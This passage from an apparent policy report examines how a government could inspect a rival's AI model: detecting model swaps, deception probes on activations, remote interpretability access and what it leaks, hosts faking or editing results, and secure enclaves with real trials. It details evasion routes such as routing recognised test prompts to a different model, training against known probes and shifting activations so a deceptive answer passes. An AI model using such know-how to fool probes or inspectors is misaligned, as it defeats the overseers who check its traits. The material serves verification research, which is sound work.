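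Differences between machines make the comparison less sensitive. When the researchers pooled results from several types of chip and ways of dividing the work, the basic version of the method could no longer reliably distinguish a sampling temperature of 1.1 from 1.0 on one of the three models. On that model, a different but legitimate software package caused gaps about as large as those from the lower-precision memory, and the researchers left the package out of their main definition of honest behaviour. Two governments would also have to decide which setups count as honest, and a host with something to hide would ask for a generous tolerance. Agreeing on one chip type and software version would leave less to dispute. On fixed hardware, suitable software can remove much of the variation.

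Karvonen and colleagues also tested a method that compares compressed activations, which needed only two tokens to identify the 4-bit copy. But a host could defeat this method by generating a reply with a different model, running the finished text through the committed model and logging the activations from that second pass. Those activations would match perfectly, although the committed model did not write the reply. An inspector who wants to know which model the host uses therefore has to check how the tokens were chosen, even if the finding is about activations.

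### How many records to check

If a share f of the records came from another model, and the inspector checks n of them at random, then

chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With f at 1% and 300 checks, this is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The size of the full log hardly matters if it is much larger than the sample. With f at 0.1%, reaching the same probability takes about 3,000 checks.

This assumes that the inspector can recognise every mismatch. If it recognises only half of them, the chance of catching at least one in 300 checks drops to 78%. Numerical noise can also make genuine records look wrong. If it does so for 1% of them, 300 checks will produce about three false mismatches, as many as a real substitution rate of 1% would. The inspector would then have to check whether there are more mismatches than noise can explain, and re-run the suspicious records on hardware as close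 as possible to the original.

The calculation also assumes that the log is complete, which is harder to ensure. A host that wants to hide a model can leave that model's work out of the log. To rule this out, Baker and colleagues would have the inspector also establish that the declared work accounts for what the known data centres did, and that no secret data centres exist. That requires other evidence, such as hardware that records the chips' work.

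Even if the log is complete, a random sample can miss a rarely used model. If the developer's own researchers use a more dangerous model that produces one in every 10,000 records, a random sample of 300 records would include one of them only about 3% of the time. A model used inside the company may be the one that worries the inspector, so the inspector should sample records of internal use separately.

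### Detecting a swap from the outputs

Several research groups have tried to identify a model from its answers alone, mostly to catch dishonest resellers. These methods are attractive for inspections between rival states because the host would have to reveal very little, but some of them require things that an inspector lacks.

One approach measures how surprising each reply is to the model that supposedly wrote it. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, calculate a standardised score:

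z = (actual surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

Honest providers use different settings, which shift the scores of all their replies together. The method corrects for this by finding the single temperature that best centres the scores, then counts the replies that still score above 3. It raises an alarm if the count is higher than any of a range of legitimate settings would normally produce.

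The researchers tried this on 26 honest services and simulated cheating by mixing in replies from other models. The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on any honest service. When a substitute wrote 10% of 200 replies, the method caught it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups. The hardest substitute to catch was the previous release of the same model, which a host would also have at hand. With short replies, the detection rate was 33% or 42%, depending on who served the old release. With long replies from the developer's own platform, it was never above 7%, even when the old model wrote a quarter of 400 replies. The inspector would also need the claimed model's weights to calculate the scores, so this test would have to run wherever the host keeps the committed file.

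In *KBF*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) avoid that requirement. They ask a model for obscure numerical facts and keep the questions that it repeatedly answers the same way, right or wrong. Other models tend to make different mistakes. The tester puts the same questions to the suspect service and counts the disagreements. If the real model contradicts itself on at most 5% of questions, then 300 questions should produce no more than about 15 disagreements on average, and 30 or more would occur by chance in fewer than one in a thousand tests.

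Across 16 commercial models, this test caught all 155 swaps for a model in the same or a lower price class, and raised no false alarms in 16 checks of the genuine model. It also worked when the researchers added role instructions, documents or more randomness. But all 16 models were separate products. A copy of the real model with one trait trained away would probably give the same answers about obscure facts, including the same wrong answers, so the test might well miss the swap.

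The method also requires a link to a model the tester already knows is genuine. An inspector could establish one by putting the questions to the committed weights under agreed conditions, then asking them again later through the host's public service. That would link the committed file to the service but reveal nothing about models the host keeps for internal use. A host that recognised the questions could also send them to the right model and everything else to another, an evasion that *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes for commercial providers. Fang and colleagues therefore recommend questions that look ordinary and that the tester can renew in private.

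Very small changes require a more sensitive test. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) sends a model the single letter "x" and records the probabilities it assigns to the most likely next tokens. Repeating this and comparing the averages could detect changes as small as one step of further training. Over 290 altered versions of five small open models, the method's AUROC was 0.915, against 0.670 for an older method that compares texts. A light form of retraining that adds a small set of extra weights was hard to detect with every method. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) achieves similar sensitivity from the output text alone, using prompts for which two next tokens are almost tied, so that a slight change to the model changes which one it outputs.

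These tests could reveal that a host retrained its model between visits, but they cannot show that the model was genuine on the first visit. They also react to new chips or software, not just new weights. Zhang and colleagues had the same problem with a test that asks models for random numbers. It flagged 14 of 15 pairs of providers that were serving the same model, apparently because of real differences in compression and software. They reported a 1.7% false-positive rate for detecting partial substitution, but when Fang and colleagues ran the method, it wrongly flagged 4 of 16 genuine models. Fang and colleagues were promoting a competing method, so their figure may overstate the error rate, but a government should not accuse a rival based on either number.

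A mismatch can also be accidental. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues mention a fault at Anthropic in 2025 that at its peak affected 16% of requests to one model and went unnoticed for weeks. A developer can be wrong about how its own service is running, so the inspector should ask for an explanation before alleging fraud.

### Keeping probes and prompts secret

Developers can train a model in ways that weaken a known probe. The host should therefore commit to its weights before it learns which probe and prompts the inspector will use. The host could still have prepared the model for probes in general, but not for the inspector's particular probe.

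The host will object to running secret software alongside the model's weights, because the software could be used to steal them. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, lists "transparent infrastructure; secret test content" among its best practices, which suggests a compromise. The host examines all the code that loads the model, records activations and sends out results, but does not see the test questions or the numbers that make up the probe.

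The inspector should make its own commitment to the probe, threshold and questions before it sees any results. Otherwise the host could reasonably suspect that the inspector adjusted the threshold afterwards to get the answer it wanted. The inspector must add a long random number to this file before hashing it, because a threshold is short enough that the host could otherwise discover it by hashing guesses until one matched.

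If the two sides later disagree, the inspector can reveal the file and the random number, and the host can check them against the string. But the host could then train its next model against that probe, so an inspector who expects to return needs several probes, because each may be useful only once. The host already knows any probe it published itself, so a clean result from one is weaker evidence about any model trained after publication.

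### What a clean result is worth

The value of a result depends on how likely the trait seemed beforehand, how good the test is, and how easily the host could have swapped the model. Suppose, for illustration, that the inspector initially sees a 50% chance that the model has the trait, and that the test detects it 90% of the time with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

In a hypothetical set of 200 inspections, the trait is present in 100. The test misses it in 10 of those and correctly clears 99 of the other 100. Of the 109 clean results, 10 are wrong, so a clean result lowers the probability of the trait from 50% to about 9%.

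If a host whose model has the trait substitutes a harmless one undetected 30% of the time, about 30 of the 100 models with the trait get a clean result because the inspector never tests them. The test misses 7 of the other 70. That makes about 37 wrong clean results alongside the 99 correct ones, so a clean result lowers the probability that the host's model has the trait only to about 27%.

| Chance of an undetected swap when the trait is present | Probability of the trait after a clean result | Probability of the trait after a positive result |
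|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9% | 99% |
| 10% | 16% | 99% |
| 30% | 27% | 98% |
| 50% | 36% | 98% |

With a 30% chance of a swap, a clean result from the original probe leaves a 27% probability that the real model has the trait. A probe that never missed the trait would lower this only to 23%, while keeping the original probe and reducing the chance of a swap to 10% would lower it to 16%. An inspector with limited time and bargaining power may therefore gain more from confirming the model's identity than from improving the probe.

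A 90% detection rate is also optimistic for hidden objectives, as Cooney and colleagues' results suggest. If the test caught the trait only 10% of the time, a clean result would lower the probability that the model has the trait from 50% to 48%, even if swapping models were impossible.

Harack and colleagues describe the burden of proof for negative claims as asymmetric. One sound positive result is enough to show that a model has a trait, but a negative result applies only to the file tested and the tests used.

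### When a positive result serves the host

A swap hardly affects the last column of the table because a denying host would use it to avoid a positive result. A positive result therefore goes against the host's interest, and the inspector can be fairly confident in it. If the result is clean, as the host wanted, the inspector should ask how the host could have arranged it.

A positive result needs the same suspicion if the host would benefit from it. Suppose a host whose model lacks the trait could fake it undetected 30% of the time, for instance by presenting a specially trained model. About 31 of the 100 models without the trait would then test positive, alongside the 90 true positives. The probability that the host's model has the trait, given a positive result, would be about 75% instead of 99%.

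A host would be most tempted to plant a false positive under an agreement that stops training on both sides. A host that is behind or short of chips would lose less from a halt than its rival. The host's government and its developer may also want different things, since a government that wants a reason to take control of a company might welcome evidence that the company's model is dangerous. The host could also set a trap by letting the inspector confirm a planted finding and then revealing that it was planted, so that nobody believes the inspector's next accusation.

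The inspector can look at what the host has given up because of the announcement. A government that withdraws the model from its own ministries and companies, and lets the inspector confirm this, has lost something valuable. If it keeps using the model while asking its rival to stop, the inspector has good reason to demand fresh data, permission to run its own probe, and proof that the flagged checkpoint is the one in use.

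## What does remote access to a model's internals show and leak?

An inspector can run its own probe without visiting the host's data centre if the host offers structured access. The model stays on the host's server, and the inspector sends prompts along with instructions such as "record the activations at layer 40" or "add this direction at layer 20". The server checks that the host permits each operation, runs the model, and returns activations, probe scores or text from the steered model.

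Keeping the weights on the server prevents the simplest kind of leak. In February 2023 Meta gave copies of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the complete weights ended up on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) cites the case as an example of accidental exposure. But the activations a server sends out still carry information about the weights. The inspector also has to reveal at least some of its test to the host.

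### Tools for remote measurement

The UK AI Security Institute publishes one suitable tool, *vLLM-Lens*, which Alan Cooney developed. It extends vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models. In the examples on the *vLLM-Lens* package page, a request is an ordinary prompt with extra settings. One setting lists the layers to record, and another gives a steering direction, its strength, and the layers and token positions where the server should add it.

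vLLM processes prompts from many users together, so the tool keeps track of which activations belong to which request. This lets it steer one user's answer without affecting anyone else's. It compresses the recorded activations without losing any detail and returns them with the reply.

The computing requirements are modest. In the developers' benchmark, running three lie-detection probes on 371 role-play prompts took under four and a half minutes on Kimi K2.5, an open model with a trillion weights, using 16 Nvidia H100 chips. On a much smaller model, recording one layer's activations for every token made vLLM about 20% slower. Testing the full-size model is useful because traits may not appear in smaller ones. The developers cite a study that found test awareness in Kimi K2.5 but not in the smaller models it examined.

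*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes a more flexible system. A researcher writes an experiment in ordinary Python code, and the NNsight software converts it into an "intervention graph", which lists the operations to perform and the points in the model where each one reads and writes values. The server inserts these operations into the model's computation and returns only the values the researcher marked for saving. In one example, the researcher gives Llama 3.1 8B the prompt "The truth is the" and sets three numbers inside one layer to 10, which reverses the meaning of the model's output, for instance from "truth" to "lie".

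The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service funded by the US National Science Foundation, runs such graphs on large open models. According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, its computing resources are available to users with a US affiliation or collaborator. A Chinese research group would therefore need a US collaborator to study even an open model on NDIF.

A host that wanted to protect its weights could not offer NNsight unchanged, because the software also lets users read and change the weights and run training loops. The host would have to block all of this, which it could do fairly easily by checking each graph against a list of permitted operations before running it. *vLLM-Lens* needs fewer restrictions because it reads and changes only the lists of numbers that pass from one layer to the next, though the host would still have to stop users loading add-on weights. *vLLM Hook v0* (2026),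 a similar tool, separates monitoring from steering, so a host could allow monitoring alone.

Researchers built these tools for open models, whose weights anyone can download. Using them on a closed model would mean relying on the software to protect the weights, which its developers had no particular reason to design it to do.

### Access levels

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access for outside evaluators, each including everything in the levels below it.

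| Level | Access to the model | Information about the model | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Prompts, replies and written reasoning; saved checkpoints; versions without safety training; safety filters on or off | Minimal | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Adds further training on the evaluator's data, control over how the model chooses words, probabilities of output tokens, and the safety filters' responses | Substantial | At least 20 business days |
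| AL3 | Adds all activations, gradients and logits (raw scores for every possible next token), custom training objectives, and full access to the safety filters | Comprehensive | More than 20 business days |

As of January 2026, outside evaluators had not yet piloted white-box access on closed models. Evaluators also got far less time than the table suggests. Those who tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week.

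A probe check doesn't fit neatly into any of these levels. Charnock and colleagues describe a limited view of activations as grey-box access, but they list no activations under AL2 and all of them under AL3. Hurel and colleagues use the same three labels but put "selected activations" at AL2. Two governments could sign an agreement for AL2 access and then disagree about whether it covers the single layer the probe reads.

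AL2 also includes further training of the model, which a rival host would probably resist more than a request for one layer's activations. Charnock and colleagues say parties can treat their taxonomy as a menu, and rival governments would do better to use it that way. The agreement should name the layers, token positions and operations.

### The risks of reading and changing internals

Hurel and colleagues compiled an Access–Risk Matrix for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. It rates how much each kind of access contributes to each security risk. A "high" rating means the attack would be significantly harder without that access. The ratings for model internals are below, with ordinary prompting for comparison.

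| Risk | Sending prompts | Reading internals | Changing internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Medium | High | Medium |
| Capability reconstruction (learning enough to build a similar model) | Low | Medium | Not applicable |
| Model manipulation (lasting changes to the model) | Not applicable | Not applicable | High |
| Jailbreak or safety bypass | High | Medium | High |
| Weaponisation (using the model to cause harm) | Medium | Medium | High |
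| Accidental exposure | Low | High | Medium |
| Credential compromise (stolen logins) | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Access that continues after the test | Medium | Not applicable | High |

The categories are too broad for a probe check. "Reading internals" covers both activations and weights, and its theft risk is rated high because someone could copy the weights directly. A server that returns one layer's activations doesn't allow that, so its theft risk should be lower. "Changing internals" groups steering with retraining and removing safety controls. Steering stops when the request ends, so it poses little risk of lasting manipulation. The high jailbreak rating still seems right, because an inspector could use steering to suppress the model's refusals during the request.

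Other features of the study make the risks look smaller than they would be between rival states. Google supported the project, 39 experts contributed, and the authors call the ratings indicative. They considered evaluation companies and independent researchers but excluded government regulators. Many of their safeguards are contractual, such as promises to destroy data or not to train a competing model, and would do little to deter a government from copying a rival's frontier model.

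### How much data leaves the server

The volume of data depends mostly on what the server returns. Assume a model with 80 layers, each producing a list of 8,192 activations per token, and two bytes for each number:

80 × 8,192 × 2 bytes = 1,310,720 bytes, or about 1.3 MB per token

A test with 10,000 prompts of 500 tokens contains five million tokens, so recording everything would produce about 6.6 TB. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up 2 TB. The inspector would receive more than three times as much data as the weights file contains. A check of one probe needs far less than that:

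| What the server returns for 10,000 prompts of 500 tokens | Volume | What the host has to see |
|---|---|---|
| Activations from every layer, for every token | 6.6 TB | The prompts |
| Activations from one layer, for every token | 82 GB | The prompts and the layer |
| Activations from one layer, for one token per prompt | 164 MB | The prompts, the layer and the position |
| Steered replies of 500 tokens each | About 20 MB | The prompts and the steering direction |
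| One probe score per prompt | 20 kB | The prompts and the probe |

Tlaie and Farrell suggest limiting bandwidth to make large-scale theft slow and easier to notice. At one megabit per second, 6.6 TB would take about 20 months to send, while the 164 MB for one token per prompt would take 22 minutes. Exporting only one layer may not hinder the inspector much, since Goyal and colleagues found that extra layers barely improved their probes on familiar kinds of lies.

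These volumes limit how much the host can lose through the returned data. Even if every bit of the 20 kB of scores revealed something new about the weights, the scores would supply only a hundred-millionth of the information needed to write out the 2 TB weight file.

The amount of information leaked may be much smaller than the limit. Sending the same prompt twice doubles the volume of activations but reveals almost nothing new. Even varied prompts produce activations that overlap heavily, so 6.6 TB of activations is not equivalent to three copies of the model.

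Even a single token's activations from every layer reveal that the model has 80 layers and a width of 8,192, which a developer may regard as a trade secret. A thief may also need less than the full 2 TB, since a compressed copy or a good imitation would be enough for most purposes. The limit covers only the data the server is supposed to send, and Tlaie and Farrell warn that a sophisticated attacker could also learn from response times or power consumption.

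### How activations can reveal weights

Much of the computation inside a layer is linear, meaning that each output is a weighted sum of the inputs. Anyone who sees enough inputs and their corresponding outputs can calculate the weights using school algebra.

Take a step with two inputs and two outputs, which has four unknown weights. Suppose the input (1, 1) produces (3, 2) and the input (1, 2) produces (4, 5). If a and b are the weights for the first output, then

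a + b = 3
a + 2b = 4

so b = 1 and a = 2. The same calculation for the second output gives −1 and 3. Two observations have revealed all four weights.

In general, if the columns of X are the inputs, the columns of Y are the outputs and W is the table of weights, then

Y = WX, so W = YX⁻¹

This works when there are as many independent inputs as numbers in each input. For a linear step with 8,192 inputs and 8,192 outputs, 8,192 tokens could determine about 67 million weights. Seventeen prompts of 500 tokens contain 8,500 tokens. Rounding errors would increase the number of tokens needed in practice, but it would still be small compared with a normal test set.

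The calculation requires the input and output of the same linear step. The lists passed between complete layers have also gone through non-linear steps, so simple algebra can't recover the weights from them. An attacker could still train another network to imitate the layer, but that is harder and gives only an approximation. A host is therefore safer exporting the lists between layers, as *vLLM-Lens* does, than the inputs and outputs of every component, as NNsight does. It should also avoid returning complete final-layer activations together with complete logits, because in most models only a rescaling and one linear step separate them.

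Published research shows a real risk that remote access will leak parts of a model, though the extent of that risk for a frontier model is unclear. Charnock and colleagues cite work showing that the probabilities a model assigns to its output tokens can reveal its width. They also cite earlier studies as evidence that an evaluator might use activations and gradients to recover internal parameters, embedding layers or even weights. An embedding layer turns each token into its first list of numbers. It would contain about a billion weights, or 0.1% of a trillion-weight model, assuming a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and a width of 8,192. Recovering it would embarrass the developer but would not give anyone a working copy of the model.

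Charnock and colleagues think developers can reduce these risks by keeping the weights on their own servers and giving evaluators access through a controlled interface. That is plausible when the evaluator is a company whose business depends on its reputation. But an intelligence service could combine the exported data with stolen documents or an open model of similar design, and nobody has published a test of how well that would work.

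Distillation is a slower form of theft that requires no access to a model's internals. A developer trains a new model to imitate another model's replies. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek might have done this to OpenAI's models, as Hurel and colleagues note. An inspection would probably involve far fewer prompts than distillation, but American officials would have the allegation in mind when deciding what a Chinese inspector may export.

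### Why scores are safer, and how they can leak

A probe score combines 8,192 activations into one number, and many different lists of activations would give the same score. The inspector learns only how far the activations point in one direction. This makes scores much safer to export than activations, provided the host limits the number of probes.

The toy model from earlier produced the activations (1.5, 0.2, 0.8). If the inspector sends a "probe" with weights (1, 0, 0) and no constant, its score is 1.5, the first activation. Two more such probes would reveal the other two. On the larger model, 8,192 probes would reveal the complete list, which the inspector could then use like any other exported activations. With a limit of ten probes per prompt, the inspector would see ten directions out of 8,192.

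The host could go further and return only whether each score passed the threshold. Ten thousand yes-or-no answers fit in 1.25 kB. But then the inspector could not calculate an AUROC or correct a badly placed threshold.

Tlaie and Farrell also mention differential privacy, which adds random noise to results so that the results reveal less about any one input. In a probe check, the noise would cause extra errors. The two sides would have to agree in advance on how much noise to add, since the host could otherwise blame noise for any result it disliked.

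### What the host learns about the inspector's test

Limiting the inspector to scores protects the weights but reveals the probe to the host, because the inspector has to send the probe to the host's server. If the inspector downloads activations instead, it can apply the probe on its own computers, and the host never sees it. Steering requires the inspector to reveal the direction, because the server has to add it to the model's activations.

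In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) call this a mutual privacy problem, in which each side needs information that the other wants to keep private. They argue that most proposals for secure evaluation protect the developer's privacy but neglect the evaluator's.

In all of these arrangements the host can read the prompts, and a developer that runs the server can observe everything an evaluator does on it. Some developers promise certain customers that they will keep no records, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an evaluator could verify such a promise. Because of this risk, the organisers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, made a separate "semi-private" set of questions for commercial models and kept their fully private set away from the developers' servers.

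When one government inspects another's model, the inspector's prompts could give away much more than a benchmark's answers. They might reveal which behaviour the inspector suspects, and perhaps what its intelligence services have told it. Questions about weapons or cyberattacks could contain sensitive knowledge. The probe would show how advanced the inspector's research is.

Bucknall and colleagues compare the risk that a developer will change a model's behaviour during a test with the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Software in some Volkswagen cars used the steering wheel's position, the speed, the running time and the air pressure to recognise an official test, and weakened the emission controls the rest of the time. Volkswagen needed this software because other people operated the cars. An AI developer usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the system throughout, so it can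 change the model's behaviour without software to recognise the test.

An inspector could make the host's task harder by sending 99 decoys along with the one probe it cares about, so that the host doesn't know which result matters. The scores for 10,000 prompts would take up 2 MB instead of 20 kB, and the inspector would see 100 of the 8,192 directions at the chosen position. The host might accept that disclosure, but it could keep all 100 probes and train its next model against every one.

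One argument for letting the host see the whole test is that the host knows its own model best and could point out mistakes. Bucknall and colleagues quote Anthropic's reflections on an early audit by the organisation now called METR. After reading the final report, Anthropic's staff realised that they could have helped the auditors find more concerning behaviour if they had known more about the method. A host might offer the same help if it has announced a finding and wants its rival to believe it. A host that denies the finding has less reason to help, and the inspector would have less reason to trust its advice.

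The host also has a legitimate reason to examine the probes, because it needs to know that they do not read out whole lists of activations. Harack and colleagues' compromise, in which the host examines the software but not the secret test content, does not work on a server that the host controls. Encryption protects the prompts and the probe in transit, but the server normally has to decrypt them to use them.

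### The host can invent the numbers

Even if the host accepts the leakage and the inspector accepts the exposure, the inspector has no proof that the results came from the model, because the host operates the server and can change anything before sending it.

Scores are the easiest to fake. The host could produce a clean result by generating 10,000 plausible numbers below the threshold without running the model. A host that wanted to raise a false alarm could generate numbers above it.

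Faking activations takes a little more work. The host could run the model honestly and then edit the activations. In the toy example, subtracting 1.2 from the first activation was enough to make the flagged answer pass. If the host makes that change only in the copy it sends to the inspector, the model's reply stays the same and nothing looks wrong. A host that didn't know the inspector's probe could remove the directions that its own deception probes use, but it couldn't be sure these were the right ones, since a model may have dozens of informative directions.

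The inspector can look for inconsistencies. Sending the same prompt twice should produce nearly the same activations. Steering at layer 20 should change the later layers but not the earlier ones. Prompts with a known answer should produce the expected scores. A host that made up numbers carelessly would fail some of these checks. But a host that edited every list of activations by the same rule could pass the first two checks, and because it can read the prompts, it may recognise the ones with known answers. A host that ran a different model and reported its numbers accurately would return consistent results for the wrong model.

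Logs don't solve this either. Tlaie and Farrell propose recording the results on a blockchain, a shared record that is very hard to alter afterwards. That would stop the host from changing a result later, but not from recording a made-up result in the first place.

Exporting less data protects the weights better but also makes the data easier to falsify, because the inspector has fewer ways to check it. An inspector that receives data from several layers can compare the layers with each other and with the model's reply, but one that receives only a single score per prompt has almost nothing to compare.

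As with a swapped model, a result that goes against the host's interest is still credible, but a clean result may be no evidence that the model lacks the trait. In the earlier example of 200 inspections, if every host with something to hide could falsify its results undetected, all 100 models with the trait would appear clean, along with 99 of the 100 without it. A model with a clean result would then have a 100 in 199 chance of having the trait, or about 50%, roughly the same as before the inspection.

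## How does a secure enclave let two governments run an agreed test?

On an ordinary server, the operator can read the inspector's prompts and probe, and can send back made-up results. A secure enclave is a part of a computer that the chip prevents the operator from reading or altering. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes an enclave's two guarantees as privacy, meaning the operator cannot see the data, and veracity, meaning the operator cannot claim to run one program while running another.

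Two governments could put the host's model and the inspector's test in the same enclave, run a program that both have approved, and take out only the results they agreed to release. This assumes that both sides trust the chipmaker and that nobody tampers with the hardware, which rival states may not accept.

### Hiding the data from the machine's operator

When an enclave starts, the processor creates a new encryption key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave writes to memory. The key never leaves the chip, so an operator who copies the memory gets only encrypted data. The chip destroys the key when the enclave stops. Software inside the enclave encrypts anything it saves to disk, using keys held only in the protected memory.

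The chip still has to decrypt the weights and prompts to compute with them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) notes that methods for computing directly on encrypted data are too immature for large models. These models run mainly on GPUs, which are separate chips. In one common design, the processor encrypts the data again before sending it to the GPU, which decrypts it in private memory that the rest of the machine cannot read. The industry calls this whole approach confidential computing.

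An enclave also disables the debugging tools that engineers normally use to pause a program or look inside it, so an inspector cannot record the model's activations from outside. The recording code has to be part of the program that runs in the enclave, so both governments have to agree to it beforehand.

### Proving which program is running

The enclave runs several layers of software, from the firmware that starts the machine up to the test program. Before each layer hands over to the next, it hashes it. In the usual scheme, the chip combines the hashes into a running total:

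new measurement = hash(old measurement, hash of the next layer)

Each value depends on all the earlier ones, so changing a single layer changes the final measurement.

The chip then produces an attestation, which is a signed report containing the measurements. It signs the report with a private key derived from secret numbers that the manufacturer burned into the chip. The manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check the signature.

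A genuine report could still mislead the inspector in two ways. The host could replay an old report, so the inspector first sends a random number that the new report must include. The host could also show a report from a real enclave while sending the inspector's data to another machine. To prevent this, the enclave creates a pair of encryption keys when it starts and puts the public key in the report. Only that enclave holds the private key, so no other machine can read what the inspector encrypts with the public key.

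The measurement is only a string of characters, so it can show that the software has not changed but not what the software does. Normally the inspector could not check it against published source code, because two people who compile the same code often get slightly different files, for example when the compiler inserts the time. A reproducible build removes these differences, so anyone who compiles the source gets the same file and the same measurement. Each government can then read the source, compile it on its own machines and compare the resulting measurement with the one in the report. Trask and colleagues point out that one honest party who publishes a mismatch is enough to expose a substituted program.

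The lowest layers are an exception, because chipmakers keep the source code of their firmware secret and users have to trust it. Trask and colleagues are somewhat reassured that every customer gets the same firmware, which prevents an operator from preparing a special version for one victim.

### From sealed files to a signed result

Once both sides accept the report, they can send in their files. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) sets out a complete procedure in which the model's owner and the auditor each use the enclave's public key to establish a secret key with it, then send their files encrypted. In commercial systems, a separate service called a key broker can hold the keys instead. The broker releases them only if the attestation matches an approved policy, according to the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group.

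The enclave decrypts the files, hashes them and runs the audit code on the model in a sandbox, which stops either side's code from interfering with the rest of the enclave. The enclave then produces one overall result and signs a statement that ties it to the hashes of the model, the audit code and the test data. Schnabl and colleagues would publish the statement in a permanent log, though two governments might prefer a private log. In either case, neither government could later attach the result to a different model or test.

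The model's hash also ties the result to the host's earlier commitment, but the host could still use another model elsewhere. *Attestable Audits* partly addresses this by also using an enclave to serve the model to users. That enclave will not start if the model's hash differs from the audited one, and each reply comes with a signed statement linking it to the audit. An inspector could ask for this arrangement in the host's public service, but it would not cover models the host runs on other machines.

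Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype that ran Llama 3.1 8B in Amazon's Nitro enclaves on ordinary processors, without a GPU. It produced 1.84 tokens per second, against 202 for the same model on a GPU outside an enclave. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $0.12 on the GPU, $2.61 on ordinary processors without the enclave, and $5.80 in the enclave with the same number of processor cores. Doing without a GPU therefore raised the cost about 22-fold, and the enclave roughly doubled it again.

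The researchers also had to compress the model to 4 bits per weight to fit the available memory. They include a preparatory step in which an enclave compresses the full model and signs a statement that the small version came from it. The small version may be close enough for tests of the model's answers. But a probe reads the activations directly, and compression changes them, so the parties would have to check the probe and its threshold again on the compressed model.

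### Why both sides have to control the code

Attestation identifies a program but does not make it safe. Trask and colleagues give the example of an enclave that accepts remote logins, where an administrator could log in and change the code after the chip has signed the report. A program could also copy all the data it receives and send it out. The enclave's software therefore needs to disable remote login and tightly limit outgoing messages, and both sides need to check that it does.

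In a probe test, the host would worry that the inspector's code might return pieces of the weights disguised as scores, and the inspector would worry that the host's code might alter the activations before the probe reads them. The simplest safeguard is for each side to read all the code, but the code that runs a frontier model contains trade secrets, and the analysis code might reveal what the inspector suspects.

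Trask and colleagues propose a compromise in which each side may black out parts of its code, and a tool checks that the hidden parts use only functions on an agreed list, such as adding or multiplying arrays of numbers. No function on the list can send data out of the enclave, so code built entirely from them cannot either.

Letting each side black out code that uses only an agreed list of functions protects secrets better than it protects the accuracy of the result. The list would certainly include addition, which is all a host needs to shift the model's activations until a deceptive answer passes. The host could hide that step in blacked-out code without breaking any rule, so the inspector should insist on reading all the code between the weights and the point where the probe takes its measurement. The inspector's hidden code poses a similar risk to the host, because it could use only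 multiplication and addition to calculate a "score" that is really one of the model's weights. The agreement therefore needs a strict limit on the results as well as a list of functions.

### Two trials that tested a model's replies

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that the secure auditing systems put in place fall short of what is possible. Three trials show what has been achieved so far.

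In 2024 OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, ran a trial with the UK institute and Anthropic. According to *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, Anthropic supplied GPT-2, a small 2019 model with public weights, and the institute supplied five rows of a public biology dataset. Each side also provided a mock version of its material, with the same format but invented contents, so that a researcher could write the test without seeing the original. Both sides approved the code, the enclave ran it on an H100 in Microsoft's cloud, and only the researcher who had started the test received the result.

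Writing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the model and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and the human steps took the rest, about 96% of the time. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) gives a looser figure of under two hours for running the test. Either figure is long for two organisations on good terms checking five questions on a public model. The trial also left the model's architecture visible to the researcher, and a frontier developer would probably want to hide some of it.

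In the 2026 trial, Google DeepMind supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of its smaller commercial models. AVERI, a research institute for AI auditing, tested it with unpublished prompts from MLCommons, a consortium that produces AI benchmarks. The prompts covered topics such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and no model had processed them before. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own private prompts. The enclave ran on one H100 GPU in Google's cloud, and OpenMined's software managed the approvals. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the replies. AVERI decrypted and graded the replies from its own run.

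Trask and colleagues acknowledge three gaps in the verification. AVERI could not inspect all the code or check it against the list of permitted functions, because Gemini's code uses Google's own functions and replacing them with open-source ones would have been too much work for the project. Outsiders also could not reproduce the builds of the enclave's operating system. Its source is public, but each build uses a private signing key. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation report.

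Google therefore owned the model, ran the cloud and helped confirm that the cloud was running the right software. AVERI knew about the uninspected code and accepted the arrangement, which is reasonable for a test meant mainly to keep the prompts out of Google's training data. A rival government needs to know that the result is genuine, but under this arrangement it would rely on the host for much of the evidence. It should at least insist on verifying the chip's signature itself and building the operating system from source.

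Both trials show that two organisations can test a model's replies while keeping the model and the prompts secret from each other, but neither trial measured anything inside the model.

### A trial that recorded activations

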